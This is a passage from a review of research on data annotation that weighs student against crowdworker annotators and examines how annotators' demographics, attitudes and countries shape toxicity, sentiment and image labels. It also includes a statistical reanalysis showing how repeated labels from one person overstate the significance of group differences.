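Singh, Vanarsdall and colleagues (2022), in *Students or Mechanical Turk*, asked 30 Georgetown University undergraduates and a group of Mechanical Turk workers nine questions about tweets on guns. Pay was similar, at 15 to 30 cents a tweet for students and 20 to 40 cents a task for crowdworkers. The researchers wanted three labels per tweet but settled for two because so few students signed up.

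The crowdworkers agreed with each other much more than the students did, with an average kappa of 0.62 against 0.27. Agreement was similar on whether a tweet mentioned guns (0.78 for students, 0.74 for crowdworkers). The students agreed far less on whether it supported gun rights (0.14 against 0.66) and on whether it was spam (0.01 against 0.79), where their agreement was barely above chance.

Much of this gap could come from selection. Singh and colleagues admitted only crowdworkers with "Masters" status, which Mechanical Turk gives to people with a good record on earlier tasks, and removed those whose agreement with others fell below 50%. The students needed no experience, and the 50% rule would have removed only three of them, so the crowdworkers' experience may matter more than the rule.

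The comparison also had no answer key, so the crowdworkers' higher kappa doesn't show that they were more accurate. Removing people who disagree with the rest could make a pool less accurate. If one of the Chicago experts had joined a pool of ten social work students, the expert would have looked like the least reliable annotator on aggression.

Crowdworkers don't always agree well either. *Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* describes switching from crowdworkers to four psychologists to label counter-speech (replies that push back against hateful comments), after the crowdworkers' alpha was 0.2 or lower. But Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowdworkers drew boxes around plant tassels more reliably than students working for course credit. Which group agrees more seems to depend on the task and on how researchers recruit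 and screen annotators.

### Can students stand in for the public?

Psychologists have argued for decades about their heavy reliance on students as experimental subjects. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, collected evidence that American undergraduates are unusual even among Americans. College-educated Americans reason about morality almost entirely in terms of individual autonomy, while others also appeal to community obligations and ideas of holiness. Students also respond more favourably to other social groups than American adults do, and try harder to mask negative attitudes toward them. Student annotators might therefore be more likely than others to label an insult to a minority as toxic, and less likely to label a blasphemous joke that way, though these studies didn't involve labelling.

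*On the Use of College Students in Social Science Research* (Peterson, 2001) combined 30 meta-analyses covering 65 psychological and behavioural relationships. Results from students often differed from those of other adults in size or direction, but in no systematic pattern. Henrich and colleagues estimated that about half differed.

Hanel and Vione compared 6,352 students with 78,385 other people on five personality traits and seven attitudes. Most differences were smaller than half a standard deviation, and their direction changed from country to country. For example, students were less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany, but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. So a dataset maker can't correct for a student pool by assuming students always differ from the public in the same direction.

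Student pools are also risky for comparing countries. Chinese students scored 1.38 standard deviations higher than Pakistani students on openness to new experience, but the gap between the two general publics was only 0.15. Someone who hired students in both countries to study cultural differences in labels could mistake a difference between the student pools for a difference between the countries.

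Researchers disagree about whether students are more alike than other people. Peterson found that students were slightly more alike, while Hanel and Vione found that they varied as much as the public. But Hanel and Vione's students came from national surveys, and annotators from one department would probably be more alike than those students were.

The usual defence of student samples covers only part of what annotators do. The Monkey Cage's *in defense of studying college students* (2011) quotes the political scientists Jamie Druckman and Cindy Kam, who argue that using students doesn't in itself stop an experiment's results from applying more widely. Basil similarly considers student samples often adequate for testing whether one thing affects another, but weak for describing a population. Students could therefore suit an experiment on whether longer guidelines raise agreement. But a label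 such as "toxic" is often meant to describe how people in general would read a comment, which is the use Basil warns against. He cites a study in which students rated restaurants, a task much like labelling, differently from the public.

Most of the psychological evidence concerns people's own attitudes and behaviour, whereas annotators judge someone else's words, often under a written rule. People with different attitudes may still agree that a comment meets the rule, so a difference in attitudes is a reason to check whether labels differ but doesn't prove that they do.

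*That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from 30 NLP students, 17 activists against online discrimination and 10 AI researchers. For the dataset CADE, they judged 2,094 YouTube comments about six celebrities whom people had tried to "cancel". On a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), the averages were almost the same: 2.02 for students, 2.04 for researchers and 2.09 for activists. The gaps were wider for some celebrities. Comments about Kanye West averaged 1.61 among researchers, 1.72 among students and 1.86 among activists. Students were also more likely to read a comment about J.K. Rowling as an attack on her (18%, against 12% or 13% for the other groups).

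The close averages are only mildly reassuring, because the three groups were so similar. Of the 57 volunteers, 38 were Italian, 52 had a degree and nearly all were White. CADE shows that these students differed little overall from activists and researchers with similar backgrounds, but it contains no sample of the wider public. There were also only ten researchers, so one or two unusual people could produce a gap on a single celebrity.

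Lo and colleagues also tested six small language models against each group's majority vote. The models generally matched the students' vote best and the activists' worst. This could reflect the students' views, but it could also be due to the groups' sizes. Each comment had about six labels, of which roughly three would have come from students and fewer than two from activists. The activists' majority vote was therefore often one person's opinion, which is harder for any model to match.

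### Inexperience or background?

Student annotators can label data poorly because they lack knowledge, and their labels can be unrepresentative because they come from one part of society. Training can fix the lack of knowledge, but making the labels more representative requires different annotators.

CRASAR-U-DROIDs, a dataset of building damage in aerial images of nine disasters, seems to show mostly the effects of annotators' inexperience. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali et al., 2026) reports that 172 of the 187 annotators were high-school students, who received guest lectures and community service hours in return for their work. Each session began with a seven-minute lesson, followed by about 45 minutes of live feedback. A committee later changed 25% of the initial labels on images from crewed aircraft and 37% of those on satellite images.

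Nobody checked the committee's labels against the buildings themselves, so these figures are not error rates. Some of the changes were also unrelated to the students' judgement. When a building was split across several image tiles and its parts had different labels, the researchers kept the most severe label, which raised the damage ratings before the committee saw them.

The annotators' age doesn't obviously explain the rest. They reported less damage than the committee did in aircraft images and more in satellite images, which doesn't fit a general tendency among teenagers to exaggerate or play down damage. The committee made more changes where the images were less detailed, but the disasters and annotators also differed. Manzini and colleagues didn't compare the students with adult beginners, who might have done no better after a seven-minute lesson.

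The Chicago labels are harder to interpret. The student annotators sometimes misunderstood "asl", which these users wrote for "as hell", but a trainer could correct that in a minute, and an expert could teach them the hand gestures. Annotators who understand a photo perfectly may still disagree about whether posing with a gun is aggressive. Researchers could separate missing knowledge from different judgement by explaining the gestures and having the students label the tweets again. If the students' labels then matched the experts', they had lacked knowledge, but if the gap remained, further training would mostly teach them to adopt the experts' threshold for aggression.

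Age and race can't easily explain the Chicago gap, because all four annotators were in their twenties and one of the students was African American. The experts' advantage was their experience of a particular community, but that experience is much more common in some demographic groups than in others, so recruiting from those groups is often the practical way to get it.

### Tasks that suit a student pool

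Students are adequate annotators when the necessary knowledge is easy to teach and someone can check the answers. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning image datasets, crowdworkers matched the experts' majority vote on 96% of the images checked for being off-topic or near-duplicates, but on only 67% of those checked for a wrong label. The experts had trouble with wrong labels too, and their agreement with each other reached an alpha of only about 0.42. Students with no special training would probably show a similar pattern to the crowdworkers.

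For tasks with a written rule, a dataset maker can compare a sample of the students' labels with an expert's. *Beyond Agreement* (2025) discusses this approach for educational data, but its two experts began with a kappa of only 0.49. It rose to 0.85 after they discussed every disagreement, so the higher figure doesn't measure independent agreement. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) rates expert labels above those of students and crowdworkers, but it used only one expert, which is an even weaker standard for comparison. It also traces systematic misreadings to ambiguous guidelines.

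When the label is an opinion, student annotators' labels reflect the views of similar students. Those labels are enough for a benchmark about what such students find offensive, but a benchmark meant to represent the public also needs other annotators.

If experts are scarce, they could label only the items on which they are likely to differ from students. Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict those disagreements from what was in the images. After only 50 tweets, it had an F1 of about 0.55, against a baseline of about 0.25. This approach would save less work than the score suggests, because people had already marked every gun, gesture and joint in the images by hand.

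## Which judgements differ between groups of annotators?

Groups of annotators differ most often when they judge whether language is harmful, especially if it mentions a social group. Researchers have looked for differences in some other judgements, such as how similar two words are, and found none. Which group rates an item as more harmful depends on what the item says and whom it is about.

### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

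In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined annotators' identities and attitudes together. In the first of two experiments, 641 annotators in the United States rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, so the choice of posts can't explain a difference between groups. Five posts were hostile to Black people, for example "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearwords but no slurs.

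Annotators' attitudes predicted how offensive they found the anti-Black posts much better than their race or gender did. The table gives the correlations with these offensiveness ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's characteristic | Correlation with offensiveness rating |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
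| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |
| Woman rather than man | about 0.16 |
| Black rather than White | about 0.10 |

The last two figures are converted from gaps between group averages, each about 0.3 standard deviations. Only 13% of the annotators were Black, which makes the correlation for race look smaller, but the gap was also modest. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White annotators rated them 3.59. The two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

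These correlations treat each characteristic separately. Some of the attitudes are closely related to demographic attributes, so part of the racial gap may come from differences in belief. The largest correlation is also nearly circular, because the scale for racist beliefs measures resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and people who share those views will naturally be less offended by posts that express them.

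Sap and colleagues expected White annotators to rate the African American English (AAE) posts as more offensive than Black annotators did, because earlier research had linked racial prejudice to negative attitudes toward AAE. They found no significant difference, but the experiment had only about 83 Black annotators, too few to rule out a gap as large as the one for anti-Black posts. Conservatives and people with racist beliefs rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist, with correlations below 0.1.

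In the second experiment, 173 annotators labelled 571 posts. Two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The statistical model gave each annotator their own baseline, so a few unusually harsh annotators were less likely to be mistaken for a group difference. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, though the association was weaker. Conservatives again rated AAE posts as more racist, especially those containing a reclaimed slur (one that members of the insulted group use among themselves). Annotators' race again made no detectable difference to their ratings of AAE posts.

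Annotators' reactions to AAE may come partly from not recognising it. According to *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), annotators in Sap and colleagues' 2019 experiment showed less racial bias when they were told that a text was AAE or that its author was probably Black.

### In-group and out-group annotators

The Warsaw comment criticised Ukrainian refugees for protesting abroad, so its in-group annotators would be Ukrainian refugees. The evidence is mixed on whether in-group annotators see more harm than others in comments about their own group.

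For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of US annotators label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five annotators from each pool labelled every comment. The table shows each pool's odds of giving a label divided by the control pool's odds, so 1 means no difference.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
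|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Most of these differences are tiny and reach statistical significance because the dataset contains 382,500 annotations. Threats are the exception. If the control pool labelled 2% of comments as threats, the African American pool would label about 2.8%.

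The design may have hidden larger differences. The odds are averages over all the comments, and the researchers chose only a third of these because they mentioned the group in question. All the annotators were aged 18 to 35 and had to get at least 75% of the test questions right. The test contained no ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still selected people who broadly shared the researchers' idea of toxicity.

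On about 12% of comments, a specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall odds. Many of them could be due to chance. Two random groups of five from the same pool would differ by at least a point about 5% of the time if individual ratings of a comment had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and about 11% of the time if the standard deviation were 1 point.

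Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with these large gaps mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments that the pools rated equally on average. They take this as support for using in-group annotators. It could also mean that comments about identity are harder for everyone to rate, which would produce more disagreement within each pool as well as between pools.

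Larimore and colleagues (2021) compared White and non-White annotators' ratings of racism in a smaller set of tweets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two groups differed most on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes this as a comparison of in-group with out-group annotators. But the "non-White" category can include both in-group and out-group annotators for the same tweet. An Asian annotator, for example, belongs to the out-group for a tweet about Black people, so the comparison could hide differences between the groups within that category.

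In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched annotators to items more closely. They recruited 828 people in the US to rate 6,822 items about eight groups. The original posts came from a dataset of machine-generated text, and in nearly two-thirds of the items an LLM had added a comment before and after the post. Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each item from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

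The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of items, and the direction varied by group:

- For content about Asians, out-group annotators gave lower toxicity ratings than in-group annotators.
- For content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, out-group annotators gave higher ratings.
- For content about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, out-group annotators missed harm about as often as they saw harm that in-group annotators didn't.

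The 27.5% figure isn't strong evidence by itself, because trios from the same pool would also disagree. If every annotator had a 25% chance of calling a particular post toxic, two random trios would reach opposite majority votes about 26% of the time. The direction of the differences is more informative, since chance should raise out-group ratings as often as it lowers them. But the significance test that Suvarna and colleagues used treats every rating as independent, although each annotator gave about 48 on average, so it overstates how certain the differences are.

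The results for Black annotators seem to conflict. In Sap and colleagues' first experiment, Black annotators rated anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than White annotators did. In *ModelCitizens*, people who weren't Black gave the higher ratings. The choice of posts is one likely reason. Sap and colleagues' posts were all hostile, whereas fewer than half of the *ModelCitizens* items about Black people counted as toxic, so outsiders had more chances to see harm where Black annotators did not. The questions also differed. Suvarna and colleagues asked *ModelCitizens* annotators whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about, so out-group annotators had to guess how other people would react and may have rated posts as toxic when unsure.

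Lack of knowledge can also lead annotators to label either less or more content as harmful than experts do. The Chicago students missed most of the aggression that local experts saw, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* cites a study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did.

Suvarna and colleagues argue that in-group labels should be the gold standard for toxicity. In their experiment, the same model scored 75.2% when trained on in-group labels, 74.9% when trained on everyone's labels combined and 72.3% when trained on out-group labels. This is weak support, because the test also treated in-group labels as the correct answers. The lead over combined labels is only two items on a test set of 669. The better argument for in-group labels is the moral one that the people a comment targets should decide whether it harms them.

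### Age, race and education across four tasks

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) presents *POPQUORN*, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 annotators recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race. Of these annotators, 262 rated how offensive Reddit comments were, 459 answered reading comprehension questions, 257 rewrote emails to sound more polite and 506 rated the politeness of emails.

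Pei and Jurgens used regressions to estimate the effect of each demographic attribute while holding the others constant. They gave each item a random intercept (its own baseline) so that a group wouldn't appear harsher just because it happened to get nastier comments. The table shows some of the published estimates, with "n.s." for those that weren't statistically significant.

| Comparison | Offensiveness (1 to 5) | Politeness (1 to 5) | Reading (F1, 0 to 1) |
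|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| White rather than Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 rather than 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Graduate degree rather than high school | +0.05 (n.s.) | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Woman rather than man | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.04 | −0.03 |

Pei and Jurgens conclude that background matters in all four tasks, but they report no group estimates for one of them, rewriting emails.

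The regressions have no random intercept for annotators. Each person rated about 50 comments for offensiveness, so one harsh annotator contributes about 50 high ratings, which the model treats almost as if they came from different people. The ten age groups averaged about 25 annotators each, so a few individuals could create an apparent age effect. Other researchers have since reanalysed the offensiveness result.

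Some groups may also use rating scales differently. In the table, Black annotators and those aged 60 to 64 gave higher scores for both offensiveness and politeness. They may find Reddit comments more offensive and office emails more polite than others do, but people who tend to choose higher numbers would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test this by asking some annotators how inoffensive a comment is, so that a higher number means a less offensive comment.

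The reading task shows that groups can differ even when there is an answer key. Pei and Jurgens link the racial gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity in the US. But the scores also depend on how much text annotators highlighted when marking the answer in a passage. Many who found the answer highlighted too much, which lowered their F1, so groups could differ in how much they highlight as well as how much they understand.

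Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the original labels for the Reddit comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with those labels, and Black and Asian annotators' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably mostly White. But each comment had fewer than nine ratings on average, and in a representative sample only about one of those would have come from a Black annotator. As with the activists' labels in CADE, so few ratings would lower the correlation even if Black and White annotators had the same views.

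### Gender

Gender is the attribute with the most thorough null result. Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels in four existing benchmarks:

- In Affective Text, three men and three women rated the emotions in 1,000 news headlines.
- In a word similarity dataset, 353 people rated how similar or related 498 pairs of words were.
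- In a sentiment dataset, 1,480 people rated more than 14,000 texts from very negative to very positive.
- In a dataset for natural language inference, 493 people judged whether a writer believed a particular statement to be true.

To find out whether a gap between men's and women's labels could be due to chance, Biester and colleagues shuffled the annotators' genders up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. After correcting for the number of tests, they found only one significant difference, which was in the sentiment dataset. Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose neutral or the extremes.

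Biester and colleagues also tested whether annotators agreed more with others of their own gender, and found no significant difference on any task. Both men and women tended to agree most with the aggregate of everyone else's labels, which suggests that the number of annotators mattered more than their gender.

The null result for headlines is weak evidence. There are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three, so the test had almost no chance of finding a difference. The null result for word similarity is stronger, because many of the word pairs were chosen to reflect associations that differ between men and women or between Americans and Indians, which should have made a gender gap easier to find. Men did rate the pairs as slightly more similar, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.053), so a small effect remains possible.

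None of the four tasks Biester and colleagues studied involved hate speech. They suggest that this may explain why their results differ from earlier ones, since hate speech by definition targets people for their identity. Sap and colleagues' finding that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did fits this explanation. But Pei and Jurgens found no gap between men and women in how offensive they rated ordinary Reddit comments, so gender may matter only for some kinds of offensive content.

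### Sentiment in video clips

Ding, You and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, found that annotators' age and gender affected how positive they thought speakers were. They recruited 1,034 crowdworkers in the US and kept the labels of 886, who rated the speaker's attitude from −3 to 3 in 500 YouTube clips of people talking. Some got the whole clip, while others got only its text, sound or picture.

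The effects were statistically significant but small. Each additional year of age raised the rating by about 0.0045 points, so annotators 40 years apart would differ by 0.18 points on this seven-point scale. The gap between women and other annotators was about 0.07 points. Ethnicity had no significant effect by itself, and demographic effects were similar whether people saw, heard or read the clip.

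Ding and colleagues then tested how much these differences could change a model's score. They scored three models trained on the original labels against new answer keys, which they made by weighting annotators differently by age and gender. One key used the mix of annotators that best matched the original labels, and another used the mix that matched them worst.

| Model | Best-matching mix | US population mix | Worst-matching mix |
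|---|---|---|---|
| MulT | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.9% |
| MAG-BERT | 75.6% | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| MAG-XLNet | 76.6% | 75.4% | 72.9% |

MulT's accuracy at telling positive from negative fell by 4.9 percentage points between the best and worst mixes of annotators. Ding and colleagues' headline finding, that demographics can change accuracy by more than 4.5%, comes from this drop. The drop is a worst case, because they searched for the mix whose labels would differ most from the original ones. Weighting annotators to match the US population lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

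Part of the 4.9-point drop may also be noise. Each clip had only about 15 ratings, spread across 16 combinations of age and gender. If a few combinations get most of the weight, one or two people could determine the answer for a clip.

The results don't fully support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that these models work better for young, White and female users. All three models scored slightly higher against labels from annotators aged 30 or over than against younger annotators' labels. But the models' numerical predictions were further from the older annotators' average ratings, so which group a model appears to favour depends on the measure. Even small changes can affect a ranking. MAG-XLNet beat MulT by 7 points on the original labels, but MulT came first under the US population mix.

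### Faces and bounding boxes

*Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators from seven ethnic groups on two image tasks. In the first, 98 annotators, split equally among the groups, looked at 14 portraits each. They guessed the income of each person pictured and rated qualities such as warmth and competence. The people in the portraits had stated their own ethnicity and sex.

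In a study by Haliburton and colleagues, annotators' ethnicity affected their guesses about income, competence and status, but not their ratings of warmth. Partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors, was 0.14 for income and 0.24 for competence. These values look large partly because the groups were small. With 14 annotators in each of seven groups, partial eta squared would average about 0.07 even if ethnicity made no difference. Annotators' sex had a significant effect only on competence (partial eta squared 0.04).

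The ethnicity of the person in the portrait had a clearer effect on the income guesses than the annotator's ethnicity did. Annotators from every group may apply similar stereotypes, in which case a diverse pool would still reproduce them in datasets of faces. Annotators also showed little sign of treating portraits of their own ethnic group differently. The only significant interaction between the annotator's and the portrait's ethnicity was in ratings of how competitive a person seemed, and it was barely significant (p = 0.043).

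For the second task, 210 Mechanical Turk workers drew boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street images. The boxes' accuracy varied with the workers' ethnicity (partial eta squared of 0.08 or 0.11, depending on the measure of accuracy) but not with their sex. Stereotypes seem unlikely to explain this. Haliburton and colleagues say the cause is unclear and mention socio-economic conditions as one possibility. The groups might also have differed in their screens or their experience of drawing boxes. Haliburton and colleagues warn against concluding that some ethnic groups are generally better annotators.

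### Differences between countries

Most of these experiments took place in the US. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 4,554 English comments labelled by 4,309 people from 21 countries, which are grouped into eight regions. At least three people from each region rated each comment for offensiveness on a five-point scale. All the annotators said they had a high level of English.

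An earlier paper on the same annotations, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), reports the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. Annotators in the Arab region averaged 1.19 and those in Latin America 1.13, compared with 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and several other East and Southeast Asian countries). The widest gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, similar to the racial gap for anti-Black posts in Sap and colleagues' experiment. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers controlled separately for age, gender and socio-economic status.

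Countries within a region sometimes differed more from each other than the regions did. Annotators in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, while those in China averaged below 0.6. The Chinese figure may reflect an unusual sample, since more than two-thirds of the annotators there were aged 30 to 50. The regional differences remained after the researchers excluded China.

Half of the annotators got a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were smaller in this half, but still significant. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that a short definition did little to make annotators agree. Detailed guidelines might narrow the regional gaps further, but this experiment didn't test them.

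The regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. For one comment complaining about transgender athletes, the majority voted "offensive" in four regions, including North America, and "not offensive" in the other four, including Western Europe. With as few as three annotators per region, this split could easily be due to chance. The average across hundreds of comments is better evidence. But half of the comments in the dataset had already divided earlier annotators, so it probably shows more disagreement than a random sample would.

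Language may also account for some of the differences. Annotators in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with only 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People reading in a second language presumably didn't understand the comments better than native speakers did, so some may have guessed instead of admitting confusion. The researchers dropped the "don't understand" answers but couldn't remove guesses.

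Moral values predicted some of the variation within countries. The annotators filled in a questionnaire that included questions on care, meaning concern about harm to others. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. A country's average care score had no significant effect, and individuals varied far more than regions. One response is to model individuals instead of groups. Davani and colleagues say Kumar and colleagues (2021) did this successfully by personalising a model.

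### How the tasks compare

| Judgement | Annotators differed by | Little or no difference by |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or toxic language | Attitudes and country; race in some experiments | Race for AAE posts; gender for ordinary Reddit comments |
| Politeness of emails | Age, race and education | Gender |
| Reading comprehension | Age, race and education | Gender |
| Sentiment | Age, and slightly by gender | Ethnicity |
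| Word similarity and natural language inference | Nothing found | Gender, the only attribute tested |
| Income and character from faces | Ethnicity | Sex |
| Boxes around objects | Ethnicity | Sex |

Offensive language is the only area where several teams have compared groups of annotators on similar material. The results for politeness, reading and images each come from a single experiment, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. Gender effects are usually small or absent, even in experiments that found differences by age or ethnicity. Findings on race are less consistent, partly because some experiments included few Black annotators and partly because the posts and questions varied.

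Which group judges more strictly depends on the content. Older annotators in POPQUORN found Reddit comments more offensive than younger annotators did, but emails more polite. Out-group annotators saw less harm than in-group annotators in content about Asians, but more in content about women. In Sap and colleagues' first experiment, conservatives found anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and swearing more offensive. In a dataset containing both kinds of post, conservatives and liberals could therefore mark the same share as toxic but disagree about which ones.

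## How much of the disagreement do demographics explain?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes from the same data. Pei and Jurgens concluded from the POPQUORN dataset that annotators' backgrounds affect how offensive they find Reddit comments. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the same ratings and found no statistically significant effect of age, gender, race or education. Part of the conflict comes from how researchers handle repeated labels from one person, and much of the rest from measuring different things.

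Suppose that 40% of group A and 60% of group B call a comment toxic, and that each group makes up half of the annotator pool. A researcher could describe this in three ways:

- The average group difference is 20 percentage points.
- The explained variance is 4%. If toxic counts as 1 and harmless as 0, the labels have a variance of 0.25, and the gap between the groups accounts for 0.01 of that.
- The predictive value is 10 percentage points of accuracy. Someone guessing an annotator's label would be right half the time without knowing the group, and 60% of the time knowing it.

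All three figures are correct, but "a 20-point gap" and "4% of the variance" leave very different impressions.

### Fifty labels from one person

Pei and Jurgens's regressions had no random intercepts for annotators, so one person's 50 or so ratings counted almost as if 50 people had given them. This greatly understates the uncertainty in the estimated gaps between groups.

A regression with intercepts for both items and annotators avoids the problem:

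y_ij = β₀ + βx_j + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

- y_ij is the rating that annotator j gives item i.
- β₀ is the average rating from the reference group, such as Asian annotators.
- x_j is a demographic attribute, for example 1 if the annotator is Black and 0 if they are Asian. β is the average gap between those groups. A real model has a term like this for each attribute.
- u_i is the item's random intercept, meaning how much more or less offensive than average people find that item.
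- v_j is the annotator's random intercept, meaning how much harsher or milder they are than other people with the same attributes.
- ε_ij is everything else, including the annotator's particular reaction to that item and any slips.

The model assumes that the intercepts v_j follow a normal distribution around zero, and it estimates their spread. Without v_j, an annotator's general harshness ends up in ε_ij, which the model assumes is independent across labels. Estimating v_j requires a dataset that shows which labels came from the same person.

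Survey statisticians summarise the cost of repeated labels as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per annotator. ρ is the share of the remaining variance, after the model accounts for items and demographics, that comes from stable differences between annotators. Every label counts in full if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each annotator deviates by the same amount every time, so 50 labels from one person give no more information about their group than one label would.

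In POPQUORN, 262 annotators gave 13,036 offensiveness ratings, an average of about 50 each (m). Even if the correlation between ratings by the same annotator (ρ) were only 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so it would be about 1.9 times as large as if the ratings were independent.

### The POPQUORN reanalysis

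Maurer and colleagues fitted Pei and Jurgens's model twice, first with intercepts for items only and then with intercepts for annotators as well. The table shows some of the estimated gaps on the five-point scale, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | Item intercepts only | Item and annotator intercepts | p-value in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than Asian | +0.183 (0.045) | +0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
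| Hispanic or Latino rather than Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| White rather than Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary rather than man | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |

The gaps are nearly the same in both models, but the standard errors are about three and a half times as large in the second. Of the 16 demographic coefficients, 14 are significant in the first model and none are in the second, although two age groups come close (p = 0.064 and 0.066).

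The size of the change also gives a rough estimate of ρ. For Black annotators, the standard error grew by a factor of 3.57, which implies a design effect of about 12.8 and a ρ of about 0.24. For comparing groups, the 13,036 ratings therefore carried only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

The estimated gap between Black and Asian annotators is the same as before, but its 95% confidence interval now runs from −0.13 to +0.50. The data are compatible with both no difference and a gap of half a point, so they don't show that the groups rate comments alike. If the true gap is 0.187, an experiment with the same mix of groups would need nearly 1,500 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

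With ρ at 0.24, doubling the number of labels from each of the 262 annotators would reduce the standard error by only about 1.5%, whereas doubling the number of annotators would reduce it by 29%.

Other well-known results could have the same weakness. Maurer et al. note that Kumar et al. (2021) and Larimore et al. (2021) used regressions with no random intercepts for items or annotators. Sap et al.'s second experiment did give each annotator a baseline, and annotators with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts milder ratings.

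Some demographic effects remain after accounting for differences between individual tweets and annotators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analysed sexism labels that about 650 people gave to English and Spanish tweets. A simple regression found significant differences by gender and age, but these disappeared once the model included intercepts for tweets and annotators. Annotators in Africa were still less likely than those in Europe to label a tweet sexist. The same was true of Latino annotators compared with White annotators, and of people with only a high school education compared with those with a bachelor's degree.

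Mohammadi and colleagues also report that demographics account for 8% of the variance, but their own figures don't support this. Their model estimates a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for languages, and a logistic regression assumes a fixed residual variance of about 3.29. Tweets, annotators and languages make up 92.3% of the total, so the reported 8% is the residual.

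### Effects that depend on the item

Pei and Jurgens's model contained only main effects, which are shifts in ratings across all items, such as older annotators rating more harshly. It did not include interactions, which are shifts that depend on something else, such as the words in the comment or another attribute of the annotator.

Maurer and colleagues looked for both kinds in four datasets of harmful language. These were POPQUORN, D3CODE, Measuring Hate Speech (social media comments rated for hate speech) and a large toxicity dataset from Kumar and colleagues. The models included both annotators' characteristics and features of the text, such as how many slurs, names or expressions of uncertainty it contained.

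Each model had between 455 and 1,652 possible effects, so some would look real by chance. To guard against this, the researchers used a method that pushes weak or uncertain effects toward zero. An effect "survived" if the model's 90% range for its size excluded zero.

| Dataset | Annotator characteristics that survived as main effects | Example of a surviving interaction |
|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | None | Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones' |
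| Measuring Hate Speech | None | Among conservatives, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones, while among liberals they gave higher ones |
| D3CODE | Concern about harm to others | Women gave higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution |
| Kumar and colleagues' dataset | Whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they wanted it removed | The effect of wanting a comment removed depended on whether the annotator used online forums |

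For D3CODE, the table shows the only main effect that held in both halves of a split sample. For Kumar and colleagues' dataset, it shows the main effects that held in all three samples that Maurer and colleagues drew.

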